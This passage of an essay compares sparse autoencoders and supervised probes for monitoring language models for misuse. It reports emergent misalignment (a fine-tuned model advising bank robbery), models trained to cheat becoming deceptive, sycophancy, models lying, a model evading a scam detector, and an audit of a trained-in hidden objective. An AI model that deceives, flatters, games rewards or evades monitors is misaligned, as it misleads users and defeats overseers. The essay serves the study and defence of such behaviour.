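If three tokens have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 5, ordinary training gives each token a quarter of the weight, while training with t = 1 gives the fourth token 95%. In the physics experiment, larger values of t led to features that covered more rare tokens, and automatic labels predicted those features' activity better. The features also became broader, which Muhamed and colleagues describe as trading precision for recall. That is reasonable for initial screening, where a person will check what gets flagged. But the formula gives more weight to anything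 the SAE reconstructs badly, including garbled text, and it can make training slow and unstable.

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs from scratch on medical text instead of fine-tuning general ones. They used about 50 million tokens, less than 1% of what most Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on. Their SAEs still explained roughly 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope's, and some features had specific labels such as "infectious mononucleosis". By the earlier formulas, the smallest of their SAEs would cost about $2 to train.

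O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires. Their evidence on reconstruction and labels doesn't show that the SAE contains a particular list of medical concepts. About 94% of their examples come from a single set of medical entrance exam questions, so the SAE may fit patients' conversations less well.

Specialising a dictionary can also damage what it already knew. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, avoid this by leaving the original SAE alone. They train a second SAE, with only 1,024 features, to reconstruct the first one's error, then add the two outputs together. This table shows the explained variance for Qwen 2.5 7B when the new domain is United Nations debates:

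| Method | General text | UN debates |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Second SAE trained on the errors | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 1,024 new features added to the original SAE | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning the whole SAE | 0.52 | 0.85 |

Adding new features worked about as well as training a second SAE, but left slightly more features active per token. The biggest improvement was on Russian text, where explained variance rose from 0.46 to 0.73. The original SAE was trained on English educational web pages.

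The second SAE is small, but Koriagin and colleagues trained it on a billion tokens per domain, and the language model has to process all of them. At the rate of the earlier Gemma run, that costs about $150. The method also can't repair absorption. If a feature for "click to unsubscribe" fires in place of the general click feature, the original SAE still reconstructs those activations well, so a second SAE has little error to learn from.

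None of these studies measured recall on a list of policy concepts. The closest test is the DeepMind comparison described earlier, in which the SAE classifiers still performed much worse than a probe after fine-tuning on chat data. Targeted text is worth trying when a dictionary lacks a concept because it is rare in the training data, but it will probably improve the dictionary without producing a detector that is ready to use.

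### Reserving features for labelled concepts

The next option is to assign concepts to features before training. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) gives each named concept a fixed block of ten entries in the sparse code. The block holds the same ten learned values in every example labelled as containing the concept, and zeros in all other examples. Training adjusts these values and the decoder to reproduce the original vectors from the codes. It needs no sparsity penalty because the labels determine which entries are zero.

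The researchers tested this on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, using the vectors that represent its prompts. The concepts included hair colours, poses and objects such as guns. Training on about 1,500 prompts took 12 minutes on one GPU. They then replaced the block for brown hair with the one for blond hair, in combinations absent from the training data. They inspected more than 50 of the resulting images and judged that the hair colour had changed correctly in all of them. They acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case and that the edits sometimes altered other parts of the image.

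This design guarantees that each named concept has a place in the dictionary, but it doesn't provide a monitor. The main version has no encoder, so it can't take a new activation and report which concepts are present. El Harzli and colleagues describe a version with an encoder, but multiply its output by a mask built from the labels:

x̂ = W(encoder(x) × mask)

The mask already indicates whether the text contains a click instruction, which is what a monitor is supposed to detect. Without the mask, the encoder could flag a click instruction in any text, because training never penalised false positives.

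A developer could fix this by training an ordinary SAE with an extra term for its reserved features:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀ + μ × (error of the reserved features on the labels)

If μ is large, the labels largely determine the encoder weights for "directing someone to click", and the reserved feature becomes a linear probe attached to a dictionary. If μ is small, the reconstruction objective can move the feature away from the policy's concept. The rest of the dictionary may be useful for studying the model, and the decoder gives a direction for steering. For detection, however, the developer already has the labels and could train the probe without the SAE.

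### Training detectors without a dictionary

GAVEL, Rozenfeld and colleagues' rule-based system, uses only labelled examples. Its rules draw on 23 "cognitive elements", including telling the user to click something, building trust, making threats and discussing taxes.

GAVEL used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to write about 300 short texts for each element. Feeding these texts directly to the monitored model produced activations that matched the elements poorly, so the researchers asked the monitored model to revise each text while thinking about the element, and recorded its activations as it wrote. A typical prompt begins "Think about making threats while revising the following". This produced better detectors than feeding in the texts or asking for a revision without naming the element.

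GAVEL takes the attention heads' output vectors from a run of middle and later layers and joins them end to end. For Mistral-7B, the main test model, 14 layers of 4,096 numbers make a vector of 57,344 numbers per token. Detectors trained on attention outputs caught an average of 95.5% of misuse conversations, while those trained on values inside the MLP blocks caught 82.3%. Rozenfeld and colleagues did not report this comparison for the residual stream.

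A small recurrent neural network, which can carry information from one token to the next, reads these vectors five tokens at a time. It gives each element a separate probability, so it can detect several at once. GAVEL then marks an element as present if its probability passes a threshold anywhere in a chosen window of tokens, which in most of the experiments was the whole conversation.

For the phishing rule, the training texts might include "Click below to keep your account open" for the click element and a request for a blog post for the content element. Suppose a user later asks the model to write an email from a bank. With thresholds of 0.5 and invented probabilities, GAVEL would process the draft like this:

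| Text the model writes | Creating content | Telling someone to click | Elements found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dear customer," | 0.91 | 0.03 | Content |
| "we noticed a problem with your account." | 0.88 | 0.06 | Content |
| "Click the link below" | 0.84 | 0.79 | Content and click |

The rule fires at the third row, and the operator can stop the model before it finishes the email. An operator who wants a score instead of a yes or no can take the geometric mean of the probabilities. The highest value in each column gives a score of √(0.91 × 0.79) = 0.85. Before the click instruction, the score was √(0.91 × 0.06) = 0.23, so one missing element keeps it low.

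A window covering the whole conversation catches instructions that arrive late, but it can also combine unrelated events. If the model writes a poem and later tells the user to click "Save", the two together trigger the phishing rule. A shorter window would avoid some of these false alarms but miss some scams that unfold slowly.

### GAVEL's results

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, romance scams and racist content. GPT-4.1 wrote 150 conversations for each kind, 50 of them for setting thresholds. It also wrote 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects, such as questions about an ethnic group's history. GPT-5 checked the conversations.

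On Mistral-7B, GAVEL had an average AUC of 0.99. It caught about 95% of the phishing conversations and wrongly flagged almost none of the harmless ones on related subjects. But each category had 500 harmless conversations, so even if GAVEL flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Rozenfeld and colleagues also give some conflicting figures. For example, their false-alarm rate for e-commerce scams is 0%, 4% or 14%, depending on the table.

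One of the systems they compared with GAVEL was a classifier trained on whole categories of misuse, with about 1,000 conversations per category. The comparison supports their case for smaller elements, but only partly. Balanced accuracy in this table is the average of recall and the share of harmless conversations correctly left alone:

| | GAVEL | Whole-category classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average balanced accuracy | 0.96 | 0.92 |
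| False alarms on harmless conversations resembling phishing | 0% | 35% |
| False alarms on UltraChat | 8.8% | 3% |
| False alarms on DialogSum | 0.8% | 0% |

GAVEL is much better at separating phishing from harmless conversations that resemble it, but it raises more false alarms on general conversation. If one conversation in a thousand involves misuse, only about one alarm in 94 would be correct at the false-alarm rate for UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At the rate for DialogSum, which contains everyday dialogues between people, about one in nine would be correct.

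This may be a drawback of not needing harmless text to train GAVEL, which Rozenfeld and colleagues present as an advantage. The network learns to tell threats from click instructions and tax questions, but it is never trained on a conversation that contains none of its 23 elements. Adding ordinary chats labelled as having no elements would be easy to try.

Trained only on English texts, GAVEL caught 95% of phishing conversations in Spanish and 86% in Mandarin, with false-alarm rates of 2% and 1%. The SAE feature for living rooms, by contrast, failed on French. The same training texts also worked for models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, but they had to be run through each model again and the detector had to be retrained.

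Having a language model read the text is a serious alternative. GPT-4, given the same definitions, caught 98% of ordinary phishing conversations. When the researchers buried the harmful material in unrelated chatter, GPT-4's recall fell to 55% while GAVEL's stayed at 97%. GPT-4 is an old model, though, and a current one might miss less. In another test, where the model tried to avoid detection while running a tax scam, GAVEL caught 71% of the conversations and GPT-4 caught 91%.

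GAVEL uses only about 150 MB of GPU memory and slows Mistral-7B by about 0.7%, adding 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds the model takes per token.

These results don't show that GAVEL is better than an SAE, because Rozenfeld and colleagues didn't test one. They also didn't test a separate linear probe for each element, so it isn't clear how much the recurrent network contributes. They leave to future work the risk that an attacker might cause harm without triggering the elements in a rule.

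### What large developers use

Google and Anthropic have described similar supervised detectors for their own models. In 2026, researchers at Google reported on activation probes for Gemini and said the work had informed misuse safeguards in versions available to users. Anthropic described classifiers that reuse activations Claude has already computed, so they can check a large amount of traffic with little extra compute and pass suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more.

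These are the companies' own accounts, but both companies have trained some of the largest SAE suites and still chose labelled classifiers for this job. Passing suspicious cases to a second classifier also makes the first one's false alarms less harmful, since users notice only the alarms that both classifiers raise.

### What the labels cost

The first drawback of supervision is that somebody has to name the concept and decide what it covers. Rozenfeld and colleagues define their click element as telling the user to click, but a phishing email tells its recipient to click. The detector seems to have worked despite this mismatch. In another case, a vague definition could put the wrong examples into both the training and test data, and the scores would not reveal the mistake.

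Labels can also be wrong even when the definition is clear. GAVEL marks each training text as having exactly one element. One of its example threats includes a demand for payment, which also fits the element for sending money, but training treats that element as absent. The detector still found several elements at once in 54% of the misuse conversations it detected, so these labels don't prevent it from finding elements together, but they could lower recall for elements that often co-occur.

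The elicitation prompt might also create a false cue. During training, it tells the model to think about threats, and attention outputs carry information from earlier tokens, so the detector could partly learn to recognize that the prompt mentioned threats. The detector also works on conversations without that prompt, so it learned more than this, but a developer can check directly by asking the model to think about threats while revising a cake recipe. If the detector fires on a revision that contains no threat, the training data needs more examples of this kind.

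Synthetic examples make all of this cheaper, but a detector may learn the style of the model that wrote them. This could have happened with GAVEL, because GPT-4.1 wrote both its training texts and its main test conversations. When Rozenfeld and colleagues used an automated tool to create elements and rules for phishing examples from an outside dataset, recall was 76%, down from 95%. The automatic rules may explain part of the drop, but a developer should expect lower recall on real traffic until a test shows otherwise. The same system caught 91–98% of examples from three other outside datasets, on politics, ethnicity and homophobia. Rozenfeld and colleagues didn't report false-alarm rates for these tests.

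Each new concept needs new examples, but a new rule may be able to reuse existing concepts. GAVEL's click element appears in its rules for phishing, romance scams and e-commerce scams. An operator who wants to block fake tax software could combine the existing elements for taxation and for telling someone to install a program. Adding a new element requires retraining the shared network and checking that the old elements still work. With separate linear probes, the operator can add a probe without changing the others.

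If each concept needs 300 examples for training and 200 for testing, and a person paid $40 an hour takes 30 seconds to check each one, checking costs $100 per concept for the training examples and $67 for the test examples. The compute for the probes is too small to matter. By comparison, the Gemma dictionary from earlier costs $24 to train and $251 to label with the stronger model.

| Approach | 1 concept | 20 concepts | 300 concepts |
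|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | $170 | $3,300 | $50,000 |
| Dictionary searched by its labels, then tested | $340 | $1,600 | $20,300 |
| Dictionary searched with labelled examples, then tested | $440 | $3,600 | $50,300 |

The middle row's saving on a long list of concepts assumes that the dictionary contains every concept and that its labels lead to the right features. The evidence on missing concepts and misleading labels makes both assumptions unsafe. If the developer ranks features on labelled examples instead, as in the last row, the saving disappears. Very rare concepts would also require the much wider dictionary described earlier, which would add at least $40,000 to both dictionary rows.

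With several hundred concepts, false alarms become a bigger problem than the cost of labels. If each detector wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, 20 detectors will flag about 2% of harmless conversations and 300 will flag about 26%. Rules that require two or more elements can lower these percentages, but the operator still has to measure the false-alarm rate of the full rule set on ordinary traffic.

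## Looking for problems that nobody has named

Every detector described so far starts with a named concept, such as "directing someone to click", but some problems have no name yet. When researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. A developer testing that model would have checked its advice about cars, but would have had no reason to collect examples of it recommending crimes.

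Developers can't train a probe for a behaviour they haven't thought of, because they can't label examples of it. An SAE learns its features without anyone choosing a concept in advance, so a developer can look through them for surprises. This is the strongest argument for SAEs in safety work. Their poor results against probes don't weaken this argument, because those tests all began with a named concept.

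### Concepts as inputs and concepts as answers

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use this difference to explain the mixed record of SAEs. In detection, steering and unlearning, the user supplies the concept, and simple baselines usually do better than SAEs. In other tasks, the user is looking for the concept. A researcher might ask what makes people click on a headline, or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are especially good at these tasks. An "unknown" concept here can still be a familiar one, since a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks.

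Their best argument is that a feature with low recall can still help researchers discover a concept, because they can then label data for that concept directly and stop using the feature. Suppose a model bullies customers in 100 conversations out of 10,000, and a feature fires in 20 of those 100. The feature would miss 80 cases if used as a monitor, but 20 similar conversations are enough for a reader to spot the pattern and label the rest.

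This seems right, but it doesn't establish that SAEs are the best way to discover things. Peng and colleagues cite two main successes. One is their own work on generating hypotheses, and the other is an Anthropic study in which a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the line of verse ending in that word. Changing the features confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme, but Peng and colleagues mention no competing method in their account of the study.

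Peng and colleagues also concede that someone who thinks the important problems involve known concepts has little reason to invest more in SAEs. Most of a policy team's work does involve known concepts, since a policy is a list of them. The team still needs a way to discover problems that the list leaves out.

### The personas behind emergent misalignment

The bank-robbery case is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad task makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an SAE with 2.1 million features to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o.

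They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose. They took the top 1,000, added each feature's direction to the original model's activations, and looked for the features that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Ten features remained. Subtracting the same directions from the misaligned models' activations made the models behave better.

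The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, activates on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several others concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to imitate such characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened this tendency because these characters typically give bad advice. A team listing concepts to monitor would have been unlikely to include sarcasm.

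The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the model still scored 0% on the main misalignment test. That test first showed misalignment at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had become more deceptive after being trained to cheat on coding problems, but still scored 0% on the test.

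These results come from a fairly easy search, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They already knew about the misbehaviour, had prompts that triggered it and had a grader that recognised it. The feature separated misaligned models from aligned ones perfectly, but some of those models had helped to rank the features in the first place. (A single misaligned model was enough to bring up the most relevant ones.)

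Wang and colleagues also ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcastic ones still ranked in the top 100. Someone reading those 100 descriptions might well have become suspicious, but the researchers don't know how to test whether a feature causes misbehaviour that nobody has specified. Their impression is that they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods, but they didn't measure the difference.

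Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the approach on four open-weight models and showed that the finding extends beyond GPT-4o. Fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could bring misaligned models almost back to normal. Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

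### Hypotheses from labelled outcomes

Researchers can also use dictionaries to generate hypotheses about what in a text predicts an outcome, such as how many clicks a headline gets. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) train an SAE on embeddings, which are vectors that each summarise a whole text. They fit a regression that keeps only the features that best predict the outcome, then use automatic labelling to describe them. Each description is a hypothesis, such as that mentioning food safety problems in a restaurant review predicts a low rating.

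The description has to match the feature closely for this to work. Movva and colleagues measure how well a feature or a description predicts an outcome between 0 and 1 by

S = |average outcome when it is present − average outcome when it is absent|

and prove that

S(description) ≥ S(feature) − (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower share of texts where each is absent)

Precision and recall here measure how well the description matches the feature. Suppose 30% of headlines that activate a feature do well, compared with 20% of the rest, so S is 0.10. If the feature and the concept in its description each appear in 5% of headlines, and precision and recall are both 95%, the description's own S is at least 0.10 − 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05. If precision and recall are both 85%, this bound falls below zero and no longer guarantees that the description's S is positive. The hypothesis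 could still be true, but it would have to be tested directly.

Of the SAE's 60 hypotheses about headlines, speeches in the US Congress and restaurant reviews, 45 were statistically significant, compared with 24 for the best of three baselines. The method was also more than ten times cheaper than recent methods that rely on language models throughout. A policy team could use it to learn which properties of a reply predict a user complaint. The team would need a record of who complained, but would not have to guess the reasons in advance.

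### Searching the text that a model writes

Customers who can't see a model's activations can still study its output with another model's SAE. The method in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) runs text from any model through a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and records which of the reader's SAE features fire. The paper reports, for example, that Grok-4 asks users to clarify ambiguous questions more often than nine other models do, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash writes in a more structured way when told in its prompt that it is being evaluated.

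Jiang and colleagues compared this with asking a language model to read the texts and list the differences. The language model cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences on average. In another test, they hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The dictionary recovered the combinations, while the language model found them only in some shuffles of the data. They mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a stronger model might narrow the gap.

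The reader's dictionary has 65,536 features, but Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521. They suggest this may be because Goodfire, the company that trained it, had removed "a significant portion of harmful features". If so, anyone who borrows the dictionary to search for unknown safety problems would be missing the features most likely to reveal them.

Single features can also be too narrow to suggest a useful idea. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for changes in the behaviour of models trained to negotiate with one another. Nine of 20 hypotheses based on single features were significant, compared with 26 of 29 based on groups of features with related meanings. A language model that summarised whole games did slightly better than the grouped features on average ratings. It found broad patterns such as alliances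 against Germany, while the features picked up local ones such as ultimatums and players talking like emperors, so a developer who can afford both methods should run both.

In an auditing exercise that Marks helped to run, investigators tried to uncover an objective that the organisers had trained into a model. SAEs were among the tools studied, but the simpler method of searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good baseline. Marks took this as a sign that it is easier than he had realised to understand training data without looking inside the model. Another researcher in the same discussion said it was still unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need less access to the model and no expensive training beforehand.

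I would put semantic search first for a developer who has the training data, because it's so cheap. 

### When no data isolates the unwanted part

Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to problems that nobody anticipated. He thinks most of the value lies in overseeing a model's reasoning when the problem is known but no data isolates it.

His example is a model that answers a person's questions. It might say what it believes, or it might say what it thinks the person believes. If the model knows the right answer, the two habits look like this:

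| | The person is right | The person is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model says what it believes | Right answer, approved | Right answer, rejected |
| Model says what the person believes | Right answer, approved | Wrong answer, approved |

A probe trained on that person's labels can't learn to favour honesty over flattery. When the person is right, honesty and flattery produce the same answer, and when the person is wrong, they mark the flattering answer as correct. A dictionary might still contain separate features for honesty and flattery, which someone could recognise from other text.

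As evidence, Marks points to the classifier for professors and nurses described earlier. He and his colleagues removed its reliance on gender by identifying gender features, without any labelled data that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks says this makes him less confident that the method will succeed on harder problems, though he still accepts the argument behind it.

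Another commenter doubted that the situation arises much in practice, because interpretability takes a lot of work and a developer who put the same effort into creating data could probably isolate the unwanted behaviour.

For most usage policies, the commenter is right. Anyone who can write a phishing email can write the same email without the instruction to click. Even flattery can be tested by telling the model that a reviewer holds a false belief about arithmetic. But success on arithmetic may not carry over to questions that no reviewer can check, so Marks has a point about those questions. The dictionary would still need a feature that tracks the model's own flattery, and it isn't encouraging that some "deception" features did not activate while models lied.

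### Flagging whatever looks unusual

A developer can also try to detect unsafe behaviour without naming it, by learning what safe text looks like and flagging everything else. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) does this with SAE features. The idea is that similar texts activate mostly the same small set of features, so a detector can compare a new text with its neighbours on a few features instead of thousands.

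Their simpler version works as follows:

1. Run about 206,000 safe examples through the model and record the SAE features at the last token of each response.
2. Sort the examples into 50 to 200 clusters and compute each cluster's average.
3. Keep only the features that fire most often across all the safe examples, typically 1–2% of the dictionary.
4. Assign each new text to the nearest cluster and add up how far its values on those features are from the cluster's average.
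5. Flag the text if the total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose recipes form a cluster with averages of 2.0 on a feature for ingredients and 1.5 on one for instructions. A new recipe with values of 1.8 and 1.6 scores 0.3. Instructions for something else, with values of 0.2 and 2.5, score 2.8 and stand out.

The method keeps features that are common in safe text, so it would probably drop a rare feature for weapons or phishing. The detector flags unsafe text because ordinary features have unusual values, so the dictionary doesn't need to contain the policy's concepts. This avoids the biggest weakness of SAEs as monitors.

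Chen and colleagues tested it on requests for harmful content, toxic language and adversarial attacks. They also built a version that learns a separate set of features for each cluster and makes small adjustments to the SAE. These are averages over the five larger models they tested, which have 8 to 26 billion parameters:

| Detector | Trained on unsafe examples | Uses an SAE | AUC | Recall with 5% false alarms |
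|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | No | 0.99 | 94% |
| Features learned for each cluster | No | Yes | 0.91 | 62% |
| Most frequent features | No | Yes | 0.90 | 47% |
| Gaussian mixture | No | No | 0.90 | 61% |

An AUC of 0.91 without any unsafe training examples is impressive, but a Gaussian mixture does about as well on the original activations. This standard statistical model describes safe activations as a set of overlapping clouds. Chen and colleagues argue that any successful method must exploit the same local structure, whether or not its designers intended it to. That may be true, but a developer can fit a mixture without training a dictionary.

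None of the unsupervised detectors is accurate enough to be used alone. If one conversation in a thousand is unsafe, about one in 82 alarms from a detector with 62% recall and a 5% false-positive rate will be correct.

Unfamiliar but harmless text causes more trouble. When Chen and colleagues tried two kinds of harmless text absent from training, the simpler version flagged 12% to 92% of it, depending on the model. They then rescaled the scores within each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones. This cut false alarms on that text to 4% or less and raised the AUC to at least 0.96.

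The datasets are so large that 1% is still many examples. On Llama 3 8B, a single cluster contains more than 60,000 unsafe examples, so 1% of them is over 600, more than twice the 300 training examples per concept assumed in the earlier estimate of what a probe costs. The correction also used labels from the same two kinds of harmless text on which the researchers tested it, so the next unfamiliar kind might need another round of labelling.

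Chen and colleagues also prove that the number of safe examples needed to pick the right features grows only with the logarithm of the dictionary's width. The proof covers how well the detector learns what safe text looks like, but it can't show that unsafe text will look different. A carefully written phishing email, for example, is meant to resemble ordinary business mail. Chen and colleagues advise against replacing supervised detectors with this kind.

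The result weakens the claim that safety detection always needs unsafe examples. For a policy team, the method is probably most useful for choosing which conversations a person should read. An alarm indicates only that a text is unusual, so someone still has to work out whether anything is wrong with it.

### From a surprising feature to a working detector

Discovery and detection are stages of the same job. Barez and colleagues, mentioned at the start, similarly advise using SAEs to find out which features exist and probes for concepts already known. Suppose a furniture shop has fine-tuned an open model to answer customers and wants to know whether the training had side effects. The numbers in this example are invented.

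The developer runs 5,000 customer questions through the model before and after fine-tuning, then uses a published dictionary to rank features by how much more active they became. Most of the top 100 concern sofas and delivery dates, but one, labelled "polite disagreement", fires on replies that talk customers out of refunds.

After reading those replies, the developer names the problem and defines it as "discouraging a customer from claiming a refund that the shop owes them". Reviewers apply the definition to 1,000 random replies from each model, without seeing the feature's values. It fits 3 replies from the original model and 40 from the fine-tuned one, so the problem is real and new. The feature fired on only 10 of the 40, so a team that had used it as the monitor would have missed three-quarters of the cases.

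The developer gathers several hundred replies that fit the definition and pairs each with a similar one that doesn't. For example, the developer pairs "You could return it, but most people find the scratch fades" with "You can return it, and we'll collect it for free."

The developer trains a linear probe on these pairs and tests it on new conversations, as described earlier. The developer no longer uses the dictionary for detection.

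Removing the behaviour may be better than monitoring it. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on just 120 examples of secure code. Its misaligned answers almost disappeared. The shop could similarly look for replies in its training data that discourage refunds, correct them and retrain the model. It should keep the probe in case the behaviour returns.

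### Problems that the search didn't find

The shop now knows about one side effect, but there may be others. Suppose there are five in total, and the search has a 30% chance of finding each one independently. It will find at least one about 83% of the time, and all five about once in 400 attempts. Finding one problem is therefore weak evidence that the search finds most of them, though it suggests that the fine-tuning data deserves a closer look.

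The search can miss a problem at every stage. The dictionary may lack the concept, for the reasons given earlier, or the test prompts may not trigger the behaviour. Ranking also requires a cutoff. Wang and colleagues' 1,000 candidates were less than 0.05% of their dictionary, and a feature that fires strongly on one prompt in a million could fall below the cutoff because its average activation would barely change. Finally, the person reading the feature descriptions may overlook a problem if the description sounds harmless, such as "polite disagreement".

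A developer can estimate how much a search misses by planting known problems in test models and giving the models to people who don't know what to look for, as in the exercise that Marks helped to run. If they find all of ten independent planted problems, the developer can be 95% confident that the search catches at least 74% of problems like those. Real problems may be harder to find, because people have to think of a problem before they can plant it, and a short burst of training may make planted problems unusually prominent.

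Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one risk of mechanistic interpretability, and discuss how to combine interpretability with behavioural tests. For the shop, that means continuing to sample ordinary conversations at random and to read customers' complaints, including those about problems the dictionary has no feature for.
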